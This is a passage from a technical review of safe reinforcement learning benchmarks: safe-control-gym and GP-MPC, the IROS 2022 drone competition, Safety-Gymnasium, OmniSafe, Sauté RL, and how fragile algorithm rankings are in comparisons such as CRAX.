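3. It tightens the constraints on the plan according to how uncertain the predictions are.
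4. It carries out the first command, observes the result and plans again.

For example, suppose the supplied model overstates a 1D quadrotor's mass by 50%. The controller then applies 1.5 times the thrust needed to hover, and the drone accelerates upwards at half of g. The Gaussian process learns this error from the data, and the next plans use less thrust. If the drone must stay below 2 metres and the predicted height could be wrong by 0.2 metres, the controller plans to stay below 1.8 metres. More data narrows this margin, so the drone can fly closer to the limit.

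### How much data did each method need?

Yuan and colleagues compared GP-MPC with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) on cart-pole stabilisation and 2D quadrotor tracking. They measured training data in seconds of simulated time and performance by average distance from the target. GP-MPC started with a model whose parameters were deliberately set 150% too high.

GP-MPC reached its best performance with about a tenth or less of the data that PPO and SAC needed. On the cart-pole, PPO and SAC eventually performed about as well as GP-MPC. On the quadrotor, PPO could match GP-MPC, but only with much more data.

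GP-MPC had much of this lead before it learned anything. PPO and SAC needed around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the untrained controller. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the model that GP-MPC started with. The result shows that approximate equations of motion are useful, but it doesn't show that GP-MPC learns better. The advantage might disappear for a robot whose equations nobody can write down.

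Its practical value also depends on where the data come from. On a physical drone, 1,000 seconds of data means about 17 minutes of flight by a controller that has not yet learned to fly. Generating the same data in simulation takes very little time. In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) present a newer drone simulator that runs at up to about 900 million steps per second. They threw a drone into the air, trained a recovery policy from scratch in 0.37 seconds of simulation, and caught the drone before it hit the ground. With a simulator this fast and accurate, needing ten times as much data is a minor drawback.

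### Which methods kept within the constraints?

Yuan and colleagues compared constraint violations on the cart-pole for GP-MPC, ordinary PPO, PPO with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, and a control barrier function that learned to correct errors in its model. GP-MPC and the learned barrier function needed far fewer training examples than the safety layer to minimise the time spent in violation, but by the end of training all three performed about equally on this measure. Ordinary PPO also improved without being given the constraints explicitly, but it did not match GP-MPC or the barrier function. Scoring only the final policy would not have shown most of the difference between these methods.

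The quadrotor test was harder because the target path went outside the permitted region, so no controller could follow it exactly and remain safe. GP-MPC stayed within the constraints by deviating from the path. PPO with a safety layer reduced violations but did not balance tracking and safety well. A task with this conflict tests a safety method better than one where the best route is already safe.

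### Does training against one disturbance protect against another?

The robustness tests used cart-pole stabilisation with two disturbances, a pole of a different length and random noise in the commands. Two of the controllers had each been trained for one kind of disturbance. A version of PPO was trained with poles of many lengths, and RAP was trained against a group of adversaries that learned to disturb its commands.

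Training with different poles made PPO more robust to changes in pole length. RAP performed well with noisy commands, as expected from its training, but less well with an unfamiliar pole. Robustness to one disturbance did not carry over to the other, so calling a controller "robust" means little without specifying the disturbances.

The controllers that used a model seemed less affected by pole length than PPO and RAP, even though their model was inexact. Noise affected GP-MPC more. Yuan and colleagues suspect this was because it acted less often than the others, to save computing time, which let errors build up between commands.

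### How far tuning affects the comparison

Yuan and colleagues used these experiments to demonstrate what the suite can compare, and warned that such comparisons depend on "adequate and careful parameter tuning." They did not search for each algorithm's best settings. They noted, for example, that PPO learned more steadily with larger batches of data, especially on the quadrotor. Better tuning could therefore shrink the tenfold difference in data, although PPO would still lack a model.

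Later work on drones supports the warning. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues found in *Leveling the Playing Field* that reliably comparing learned controllers with classical ones is more complicated than it appears. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) adds that researchers rarely report how delays and backup controllers jointly affect tracking. Its results can't be compared directly with those from safe-control-gym and similar suites, because the simulated drones, interfaces and objectives differ.

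### The 2022 competition

The Toronto group used the suite for a contest at IROS 2022, a robotics conference. The organisers' page, *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* (2022), reports that 36 teams registered and nine took part in the final phase. Teams developed controllers in simulation and submitted the code. The organisers then flew the finalists' controllers on a real drone in Toronto.

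*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, had to fly through a series of gates, avoid obstacles and stop at a target. The controller received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it. Four simulated levels progressively added unknown mass, then changes to the positions of gates and obstacles, and finally new random conditions in every episode. The fifth level was a real flight.

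A flight counted as successful only if it had no collisions and no constraint violations. At each level, the top three teams received 20, 10 and 5 points for safe, fast flight. The organisers awarded the same points again for using little flight time and computing time.

| Team | Method | Points for safe, fast flight | Points for efficiency | Time in simulation | Time on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
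| H² (Singapore) | Smooth polynomial paths, replanned near each gate | 50 | 100 | about 11 s | about 11 s |
| Ekuflie (Argentina) | Predictive control that maximises progress along a path | 65 | 50 | 10–11.5 s | about 21 s |
| USTC (China) | Path planner with a learned estimate of the drone's mass | 60 | 25 | 9.7–12.5 s | 15.9 s |

H² won with 150 points, but only because of the efficiency score. On safe, fast flight alone, it would have finished behind both other teams. However, its formulas were quick to compute, so its controller flew about as fast on the real drone as in simulation, and H² won the hardware stage.

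Ekuflie's controller solved a large optimisation problem at every step. The simulation set no strict limit on computing time, so this did little harm there. On the real drone, the calculations were too slow, and the controller switched to a slower, more cautious mode. The organisers said they would enforce time limits in future.

None of the three teams used reinforcement learning. USTC came closest to the contest's theme, with a neural network that estimated the error in the drone's mass after two or three seconds of flight. Participants rated the contest's relevance to learning at 3.1 out of 5, and its relevance to robotics at 4.5. Some explained that the scoring penalised time spent learning and that the scenarios were too alike to require learning. The drone's built-in flight controller also limited what a learned controller could change. The contest therefore gives little evidence about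 whether control engineering works better than reinforcement learning in general.

The competition was also a weak test of safe exploration. The organisers had planned to check for violations during both learning and testing, but the final rules scored safety only on the last episode of each level. A single episode can easily miss rare failures. In Ekuflie's own 100 simulated flights at the hardest level, 2% had collisions and 4% had constraint violations, so a test of one flight would find no constraint violation 96% of the time.

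The group later reused the set-up for teaching. *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that all eight student teams on a Toronto course completed a simpler version on real drones. In repeated flights, the drones stayed within about 9 centimetres of the simulated path on average. Some fast, aggressive flights crashed even though they had succeeded in simulation.

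### Later releases and studies

The suite remains in use. RepositoryStats' *safe-control-gym* dates version 1.0.0 to October 2024. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym*, now lists a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. The group still offered the suite as teaching material at a June 2026 conference, according to the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab's *L4DC'26 Tutorial on Bridging Control and Learning for Safe and Scalable Autonomy* (2026).

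Researchers have used safe-control-gym for quite different purposes. *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses its 2D quadrotor to tune the settings of a conventional flight controller, without a neural network policy.

In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the suite mainly for its disturbances. They train agents to expect several sources of uncertainty at once, because two small problems together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. They test the agents on the cart-pole and quadrotor with noisy measurements, jolts to the commands and altered dynamics. Adding their method to existing safe learning algorithms improved both safety and control. But they define safety as a limit on expected total cost, as Safety Gym does, so their results don't show whether an agent would stay within a strict height limit.

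*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) applies its limits at every step. Its filter learns a model of the robot from data and adds a safety margin based on the model's errors on held-out data. On both cart-pole tasks, the filtered agent had no violations in any run and earned at least as much reward as unfiltered SAC.

The filter had a perfect record on the cart-pole, but on two speed-limited walking robots from Safety-Gymnasium it reduced violations only in some settings. The learned model was less accurate for these robots, so the safety margins were large, and the filter often found no action that satisfied its safety condition.

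## What did Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe change?

Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe kept Safety Gym's usual definition of safety, a limit on expected total cost, but replaced most of its software. PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, developed both. Safety-Gymnasium provides environments, and OmniSafe provides algorithms that train agents in them.

### Why Safety Gym needed replacing

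Safety Gym connected to the MuJoCo simulator through mujoco-py, a Python interface. According to Ji and colleagues, updates and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021. Their project notes date its last change to 19 November 2021, and Safety Gym relied on an even older version, from October 2019. The interface was also hard to install because it needed specific versions of the GCC compiler.

The algorithms had a similar problem. OpenAI had released its baseline algorithms in a separate package, safety-starter-agents, which used version 1 of the TensorFlow machine learning library. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI had not updated the package since its release, and that TensorFlow 1 had been obsolete for years. Anyone who wanted to compare a new method with the 2019 baselines had to keep old software running or rewrite the baselines.

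Several other groups had begun building suites of their own:

- In 2020, Google's Real-World RL Suite added delays, noise and safety constraints to existing simulated control tasks.
- In 2021, safe-control-gym added equations of motion and a standard way to disturb the robot.
- In 2022, Bullet-Safety-Gym offered safety tasks on Bullet, a free physics engine, and included a drone. Safety CLI's *bullet safety gym* records a later release that works with Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym.
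- In 2023, GUARD widened the choice of robots, tasks and constraints.
- Also in 2023, the DSRL datasets supplied recorded episodes for *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from stored data without acting.

Offline learning avoids unsafe exploration by training on existing data instead of exploring. OSRL, a library of offline algorithms, includes a method that imitates the safe episodes in a dataset. But collecting the data still required acting in the environment, and any harm done then is not counted in the learner's safety record.

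### New robots and tasks

Safety-Gymnasium appeared in early 2023, and Ji and colleagues presented it that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They kept Safety Gym's three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels, and adjusted the Point and Car robots, which had oscillated too much. They also added two robots, Racecar and the four-legged Ant, and three tasks:

- In *Circle*, the robot moves along a circle without leaving a bounded area.
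- In *Run*, it starts in a random direction at a set speed and has to reach the far side of the map.
- In *Velocity*, one of six simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a one-legged hopper, earns reward for moving forward but has to respect a speed limit.

Many researchers already used speed limits but had no official library for them, so they calculated the costs themselves from the simulator's output. Safety-Gymnasium gave them a shared implementation.

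Safety-Gymnasium also changed how environments return the cost, making it a separate value beside the reward at each step. In an ordinary Gymnasium environment, any cost has to go into a dictionary of extra information. The suite includes converters between the two formats. Tools written for ordinary environments can lose the separate cost value. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* lists an early fix to a standard component for restarting episodes because the component did not handle the cost.

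Researchers can build a new environment in about 100 lines of code. They choose the objects and write the reward, and the software calculates the cost from the objects. This is convenient when the danger is an object with a location, such as a hazard or a vase, but less so for a constraint like a speed limit, which isn't tied to an object.

### Does a speed limit test safe exploration?

A hazard cost depends on where the robot is, and a velocity cost depends on how fast it moves:

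$$c_t^{\text{hazard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lVert p_t-h_i\rVert<\rho \text{ for some } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c_t^{\text{speed}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}>v_{\max}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here p is the robot's position, hᵢ is the centre of hazard i, ρ is the hazard's radius, and v_x and v_y are the robot's speeds in two directions.

The hazard and speed costs pose different problems. Hazards appear in new places each episode, so the robot has to detect them and plan a way around. The speed limit never changes, and the robot can always satisfy it by slowing down. But the limit conflicts much more directly with the reward, because the robot earns more reward by running faster. Based on the scores that Ji and colleagues report, PPO without constraints spent about 48 steps per episode inside hazards on PointGoal1, but broke Ant's speed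 limit in about 958 steps out of 1,000.

The budget of 25 unsafe steps also matters less for a runner. Suppose the limit is 2 metres per second and the robot could sprint at 4. Sprinting for 25 of 1,000 steps would add only 2.5% to the distance it covers by running at the limit throughout. The best policy is therefore close to one that never exceeds the limit.

Velocity tasks do test one part of safe exploration. A robot that has not yet learned to run is usually too slow to break the speed limit, so training can begin safely, but the algorithm has to keep it under the limit as it improves. Achiam and colleagues' ant, whose costs rose when it learned to run, shows why this is difficult. Researchers can measure how well an algorithm enforces the limit by counting violations during training.

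But the main Safety-Gymnasium tables report results only for the final policy. By that measure, the velocity tasks, which set a speed limit, mostly test constrained optimisation, because the agent does not have to discover where danger lies. They also separate the algorithms less clearly. Ji and colleagues found that the constrained algorithms earned nearly the same rewards on the velocity tasks, while results varied much more on the more random navigation tasks.

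### Cameras, teams and robot hands

Safety Gym provided camera images, but its scenes were made of basic geometric shapes. Safety-Gymnasium renders images about twice as fast on an ordinary processor and offers colour images with or without depth. Its vision tasks include more realistic versions of Goal, Button and Push, and a racing task modelled on Formula One tracks. An agent with only a camera has to recognise hazards and judge their distance from the images, whereas an agent using Safety Gym's lidar receives this information directly.

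Ji and colleagues model tasks with several agents as *constrained Markov games*, in which all the agents share one reward but each has its own costs and limits. Many of these tasks divide a single body between agents. For example, two agents can each control four of Ant's eight joints, or four agents can each control two. The parts of the body travel at the same speed, so a speed limit is effectively one constraint shared by all the agents. Version 1.2.0 added tasks in which separate robots interact, which makes the individual limits more meaningful.

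The hand tasks run on Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses a graphics processor to run many copies of an environment at once. A ball falls near a robotic right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to a left hand, which then places it at a target. The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\exp\big(-0.2\,(\alpha\,d_t+\varphi_t)\big)$$

where d is the ball's distance from the target, φ is the difference in orientation, and α weighs one against the other. The reward is 1 when the ball is exactly in place and falls towards zero as the errors grow.

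The cost depends on the angles of the forefinger's joints. In *Safety Joint*, one joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but each step with the joint beyond 10 degrees adds a cost of 1. *Safety Finger* adds two joints that can bend from 0 to 90 degrees but should stay between 22.5 and 67.5. Each limit halves a joint's range, so only an eighth of the possible angle combinations for the three joints are free of cost. Such limits could protect a worn joint on a real hand, though exceeding them doesn't damage the simulated finger.

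The published analysis covers only part of the suite. Ji and colleagues compared algorithms in 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks, six velocity tasks and eight multi-agent velocity tasks. None of these used cameras or robot hands, and the project notes described the vision tasks as still being validated. Ji and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not fully covered constraints that arise when people and AI work together.

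Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe repeated Safety Gym's prediction that training would move out of simulators because the real world is hard to simulate. But their own additions made simulation faster and more varied, and they left transfer to physical robots for future work.

### Three packages from one group

Researchers easily confuse Safety-Gymnasium with two algorithm libraries from the same group, SafePO and OmniSafe.

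| Package | Contents | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Robots, tasks and costs | Environments only |
| SafePO | 16 algorithms, for one agent or several | One file for each algorithm |
| OmniSafe | More than 30 algorithms, for one agent | Shared, interchangeable components |

Ji and colleagues released SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization) together with Safety-Gymnasium and used it for the paper's experiments. SafePO keeps each algorithm in one file, which makes its particular steps easier to follow. It can also record more than 40 quantities during training, including the multiplier λ and the intermediate results of CPO's calculations. These records help a researcher find out why a run failed, for example when λ keeps oscillating.

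OmniSafe is a general toolkit for building and combining algorithms. Ji, Zhou and colleagues described it in a preprint, *OmniSafe*, in May 2023, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in September 2024. The toolkit uses PyTorch, a current machine learning library, instead of TensorFlow 1. A user can train PPO-Lag on PointGoal1 by naming the algorithm and the environment and calling one function.

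The modular design reduces repeated work because an improvement to a shared component reaches every algorithm that uses it, but so does an error. OmniSafe's *Features* reports that automated tests run 97% of the library's code, compared with 91% for SafePO. These tests catch programming errors, but they do not show that an algorithm learns as well as the original.

### How data move through OmniSafe

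OmniSafe separates the environment from the algorithm with a chain of components. During training, data go around this loop:

1. Several copies of the environment run in parallel and produce observations, rewards and costs.
2. An *environment wrapper* manages these copies. It restarts finished episodes, for example, and can rescale observations.
3. An *adapter* prepares the data in the form that the algorithm needs. An algorithm that learns only from its current policy needs fresh episodes, while an offline one needs a stored dataset.
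4. The *learner* stores the data and updates the neural networks. These usually include the policy, one network that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.
5. An *action wrapper* turns the policy's output into a valid command, for instance by scaling it or clipping it to the permitted range. The environments carry out the commands, and the loop begins again.

Several processes can run this loop at once, periodically combining their gradients (the proposed changes to the network weights) and synchronising their networks. This shortens training, but the number of unsafe steps depends on the total experience the agents collect.

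### Putting the safety budget into the state

The adapter can also change the problem the algorithm solves. Ji and colleagues give the example of Sauté RL, a 2022 method that adds the agent's remaining safety budget to each observation.

In an ordinary CMDP, the policy does not observe how much cost it has already incurred. A PPO-Lag robot in front of a hazard therefore behaves the same way whether it has had two unsafe steps in the episode or 24. Sauté RL adds a number z, the budget that remains. In its simplest form, without discounting, the rule is

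$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t,\qquad \tilde r_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0\end{cases}$$

where d is the cost limit, r̃ is the reward that the learner receives and n is a large penalty.

Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps and a shortcut through a hazard takes eight. A robot that has used 10 steps has 15 left, so it can take the shortcut and still have seven. A robot that has used 20 has five left. The shortcut would bring z, the remaining budget, to −3, and the penalty would apply for the rest of the episode because z never rises. The best policy is to take the shortcut with 15 steps left and go around the hazard with five left.

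To make this change in OmniSafe, a researcher replaces the ordinary adapter with one for Sauté. The new adapter tracks z, adds it to the observation and substitutes the new reward. PPO can then run without a multiplier, as if the problem had no constraint.

Sauté RL aims to keep every episode within the limit, so it imposes an almost-sure budget and not an average one.

The method still has weaknesses as a form of safe exploration. An untrained agent has to exhaust its budget before it can learn about the penalty. Once z is negative, further unsafe steps in that episode don't change the reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid them. It also has no reason to save its budget, so it may use what is left to cut through hazards near the end of an episode.

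### Which algorithms does OmniSafe include?

The 2023 preprint lists 33 algorithms, several of which are variants of the same method:

| Family | How it handles costs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier during training | PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, PID versions |
| Constrained update | Solves a constrained problem at each update, or corrects the update afterwards | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP |
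| Penalty function | Adds a penalty for approaching or exceeding the limit | IPO, P3O |
| Switching | Improves reward when within the limit and reduces cost when over it | CRPO |
| Model-based | Learns to predict the environment, then plans or trains with the predictions | SafeLOOP, CAP |
| Offline | Learns from stored data | BCQ-Lag, COptiDICE |
| Changed problem | Puts the budget into the state, or ends the episode early | Sauté, Simmer, early termination |

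Some methods in the preprint's table were not available to users, as the project's README (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms) marks two of the model-based ones as unfinished. The table also contains no shields or safety filters. The README lists Recovery RL, which switches to a risk-reducing policy when danger is high, but marks it as unfinished as well.

OmniSafe's later documentation does include barrier-function methods. *Supported Algorithms* lists three: DDPGCBF, SACRCBF and CRABS. Another page describes DDPGCBF, which learns the robot's dynamics with a Gaussian process, uses a solver to find a safe action and updates the dynamics model with the results. The solver described there is specific to a pendulum.

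The README's list of algorithms omits these methods, so it is unclear how fully they became part of the main library. A pendulum solver would also not work on PointGoal1. OmniSafe therefore made Lagrangian methods much easier to compare with one another than with shields.

### Maintenance and use

Safety-Gymnasium remains in use, and its development has slowed but not stopped. Ji and colleagues published its latest release, version 1.2.1, on 24 August 2023. An early 2025 copy of RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* lists 70 commits, the last made nine months earlier. A copy of GitHub's topic page *safe policy optimization* dates the project's most recent update to 4 December 2025. Safety CLI lists OmniSafe's latest release, apart from a test version, as version 0.5.0, dated 4 May 2024.

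Safety-Gymnasium now depends on outdated software, a milder form of the problem it set out to solve. Its version 0.3.0 moved to Gymnasium 0.28.1, but Gymnasium released version 1.3.0 on 22 April 2026, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*. Safety-Gymnasium's installation instructions exclude Python 3.11 because of a conflict with pygame, a graphics package that Gymnasium has since replaced. Researchers can still run the suite by installing older software, as they once had to do for Safety Gym.

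Download counts suggest that Safety-Gymnasium's environments are more widely used than the OmniSafe library. According to pepy.tech, Safety-Gymnasium has been downloaded 93,769 times in total and 2,746 times in the latest 30 days, compared with 28,670 and 1,239 for OmniSafe. These counts include automated downloads by testing systems, so they are a poor measure of how many people use each package.

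Users also have different versions of Safety-Gymnasium. In the latest quarter on that page, version 1.0.0 accounted for 43% of downloads and version 0.4.1 for about 25%. The older version predates the multi-agent tasks and the robot hands. According to the project notes, the newest vision and hand environments were too large for Python's standard package index, so users have to download them manually. A paper that reports results on Safety-Gymnasium should therefore give the version as well as the task.

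Tomilin and colleagues credit Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium with giving researchers a common set of tasks. They adapted the navigation and velocity tasks for CRAX, which runs much faster on graphics processors. OmniSafe's README lists six conference and workshop papers that used the library, and the 2026 work on disturbance rejection also used its algorithms.

Two suites from 2025 moved away from simulated robots. HASARD uses ViZDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter *Doom*, so the agent has to find its objectives and the dangers in camera images. SafeOR-Gym applies safety constraints to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. A violation there may mean exceeding a warehouse's capacity or missing a delivery, which can cause serious losses without a collision.

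## Which methods ranked highest, and do the rankings hold up?

No method ranks first across all tasks, and many published rankings change with the code, the settings or the exact cost limit. PPO-Lag usually stays within the limit, though often by giving up most of its reward. CPO often exceeds the limit on navigation tasks, as it did on Safety Gym in 2019.

### Safety-Gymnasium's main comparison

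Ji and colleagues compared PPO with eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. The table shows some of their results for three of these algorithms. Each cell gives the reward relative to PPO's, then the cost relative to the limit of 25.

| Task | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.78, 1.10 |
| CarButton1 | 0.01, 0.47 | −0.04, 1.08 | 0.08, 1.75 |
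| DoggoGoal1 | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.50 |
| Ant with a speed limit | 0.54, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.15 | 0.52, 0.56 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.72, 2.38 | 0.71, 0.01 |

On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lag ranked first. CPO earned slightly more reward but exceeded the safety limit, and PPO-Lag did worse than both. On CarButton1, PPO-Lag earned the most reward of the algorithms that stayed within the limit, but only 1% of what PPO earned.

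The next table shows on how many of the 20 navigation tasks each algorithm met the limit, and on how many it had the highest reward among the algorithms that met it. CPPO-PID is PPO with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier, and RCPO is another Lagrangian method. The other four algorithms constrain or correct each policy update.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 14 | 4 |
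| CUP | 11 | 2 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 2 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lag | 8 | 4 |
| CPO | 8 | 3 |
| RCPO | 7 | 4 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0 |

The four Lagrangian methods won 14 of the 20 tasks. PPO-Lag met the cost limit most often, but on six of those 14 tasks it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. No algorithm met the limit on RacecarButton1. In 2019, CPO's excess cost with the four-legged Doggo was larger than PPO's. CPO did better this time, meeting the limit on three of the four Doggo tasks, though these were all level 1 and the 2019 average included level 2.

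On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lag cut PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by 45%. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on these tasks. That holds for each algorithm's average over the six tasks, but not for every task. TRPO-Lag's cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit, or about 60 unsafe steps per episode. Its six-task average was still 0.98 times the limit, because most of its other costs were lower.

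### Does the same algorithm score the same in different code?

Ji and colleagues also ran other groups' versions of four algorithms on ten of these tasks, to check their own SafePO library. They used OpenAI's 2019 baselines and RL-Safety-Algorithms, an independent library. The scores often differed widely:

| Algorithm and task | SafePO | OpenAI's baselines | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
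| CPO, PointButton1 | 0.12, 1.61 | 0.70, 3.01 | 0.03, 3.25 |
| TRPO-Lag, PointGoal1 | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.94 | 0.33, 0.72 |
| PPO-Lag, PointGoal1 | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 | not tested |
| TRPO-Lag, humanoid with a speed limit | 0.72, 2.38 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.79 |

The ranking of TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag on PointGoal1 reverses depending on the code used. In SafePO, TRPO-Lag is safe and PPO-Lag is not. In OpenAI's code, both are safe and PPO-Lag earns slightly more reward. TRPO-Lag's large violation on the humanoid also disappears in RL-Safety-Algorithms, at almost the same reward, so the violation is probably not due to a weakness of the algorithm.

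TRPO-Lag's safety results were especially inconsistent. On eight of the ten tasks, at least one of its three versions met the limit and at least one exceeded it, sometimes narrowly. CPO was more consistent on the navigation tasks. All three of its versions exceeded the limit on all four, which supports the 2019 finding.

The comparison does not show what caused these differences. They could come from default settings, such as the size of the neural networks, or from chance. Ji and colleagues report results "over 3 seeds". A *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, so runs with different seeds begin with different network weights and encounter different layouts.

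Two implementations can agree closely on a simple task when each is run with more seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag on the speed-limited Ant with ten seeds in their own benchmark, CRAX, and ten in Safety-Gymnasium, where they used OmniSafe's code. In both, the reward approached 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25. Training took about 1 million steps to reach that reward in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium.

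### How good is the automatic multiplier?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the multiplier λ with the Point robot on four level 1 tasks: Circle, Goal, Button and Push. For each task, they trained PPO with about 25 fixed values of λ, using ten seeds per value, and found the value at which the final cost met the limit of 25. They then compared that fixed value with PPO-Lag, which adjusts λ automatically.

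The best fixed weight differed from task to task, and larger weights quickly reduced the return. PPO-Lag matched the best fixed weight on Circle and Goal and achieved a higher return on Button and Push. It therefore avoids a search of about 250 training runs per task, with no loss of final performance.

During training, however, the fixed penalty weight was safer than PPO-Lag, which first increased its reward and only later brought its cost back towards the limit. This complicates Ray and colleagues' argument that a fixed penalty does not address safety during learning. But finding that weight required hundreds of runs, many of them unsafe.

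The same study compared the ordinary update with a PID-style update that used only the proportional and integral terms. The table shows how often each exceeded the limit after first reaching it, averaged over six seeds.

| Task | Ordinary update | PID-style update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

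The PID-style update was much steadier on two tasks and slightly worse on one, and it failed on Goal. Spoor and colleagues tried only one combination of gains, so it might have worked there with better tuning. Stooke and colleagues had presented PID control in 2020 as the new state of the art on Safety Gym, but the evidence since then, including these results, has been mixed.

Useful values of λ also vary widely in newer kinds of agent. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt from recent episodes without changing their network weights. Its upper bound on λ was the largest tested value at which the agent kept at least 75% of its unpenalised return. This was 30 on PointGoal, 10 on CarGoal and 1 on a simpler task called DarkRoom.

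### The CRAX results

CRAX, published in June 2026, includes the largest of these comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds for each combination. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as Safety Gym's runs with the Point and Car robots. The full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and the team estimates that it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

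Three of the tasks are harder versions of Goal, Push and Circle with the Point robot. In the others, a humanoid runs under a speed limit or crouches under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker steps around hazards, a six-legged spider walks with some feet off the floor, and a robot arm reaches for a target without touching hazards.

Besides PPO-Lag, its PID version, Sauté and FOCOPS, the safe methods were:

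- *PPOCost*, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.
- *P3O*, which raises a penalty weight by 10% after a violation and lowers it by 10% otherwise.
- *CRPO*, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost.

A method wins a task if it has the highest reward among the methods with a cost below 25. The last column counts the wins again using the same published costs but a limit of 27.

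| Method | Wins at levels 1, 2, 3 | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Safe overall | Safe overall, limit of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1, 1, 0 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| PPOCost | 0, 0, 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| PPO-Lag | 2, 0, 0 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| PPO with PID | 0, 0, 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 100% |
| Sauté | 1, 0, 0 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% | 25% |
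| P3O | 2, 3, 3 | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 1, 2, 0 | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% | 88% |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. P3O and FOCOPS won most often, with 14 of the 24 tasks between them, while PPO-Lag was the most reliable at staying within the cost limit. PPO-Lag's caution lowered its reward on harder tasks. On Goal at level 3, it earned a reward of 7.0 with a cost of 18.8, leaving a quarter of its cost budget unused, while P3O earned 56.0 with a cost of 23.5.

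FOCOPS did well on navigation and with the robot arm but barely learned to move the walker, the spider or the speed-limited humanoid. Results also varied by task in the *GUARD* benchmark. With robot arms, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, while hierarchical methods, which add a layer that corrects the policy's actions, did well on both reward and safety. But the hierarchical methods struggled to learn a safe policy with the four-legged Ant.

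PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, was safe on as many level 1 tasks as PPO-Lag, but on only two of the eight at level 3. On Push, its cost was already 150.8 at level 1. These results support using an adjustable weight, although the comparison put PPOCost at a disadvantage because its weight stayed at 1 on every task, and Spoor and colleagues had shown that the best weight varies.

### How fragile are these rankings?

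Many of the failures in CRAX were by very small margins. On Goal at level 1, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, so PPO-Lag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The PID version of PPO failed four level 2 tasks with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. With a limit of 27, both it and PPO-Lag would have passed every task. CRPO's wins would rise from three to five, and PPO-Lag's would fall from two to one.

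These margins are comparable to the random variation between runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true average score. The interval extended about 90% either side of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Even 5% of a cost of 25 is 1.25, which is more than the margin by which FOCOPS lost the Goal task.

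Using only a few seeds can also make results look more consistent than they are. On Push and the robot arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

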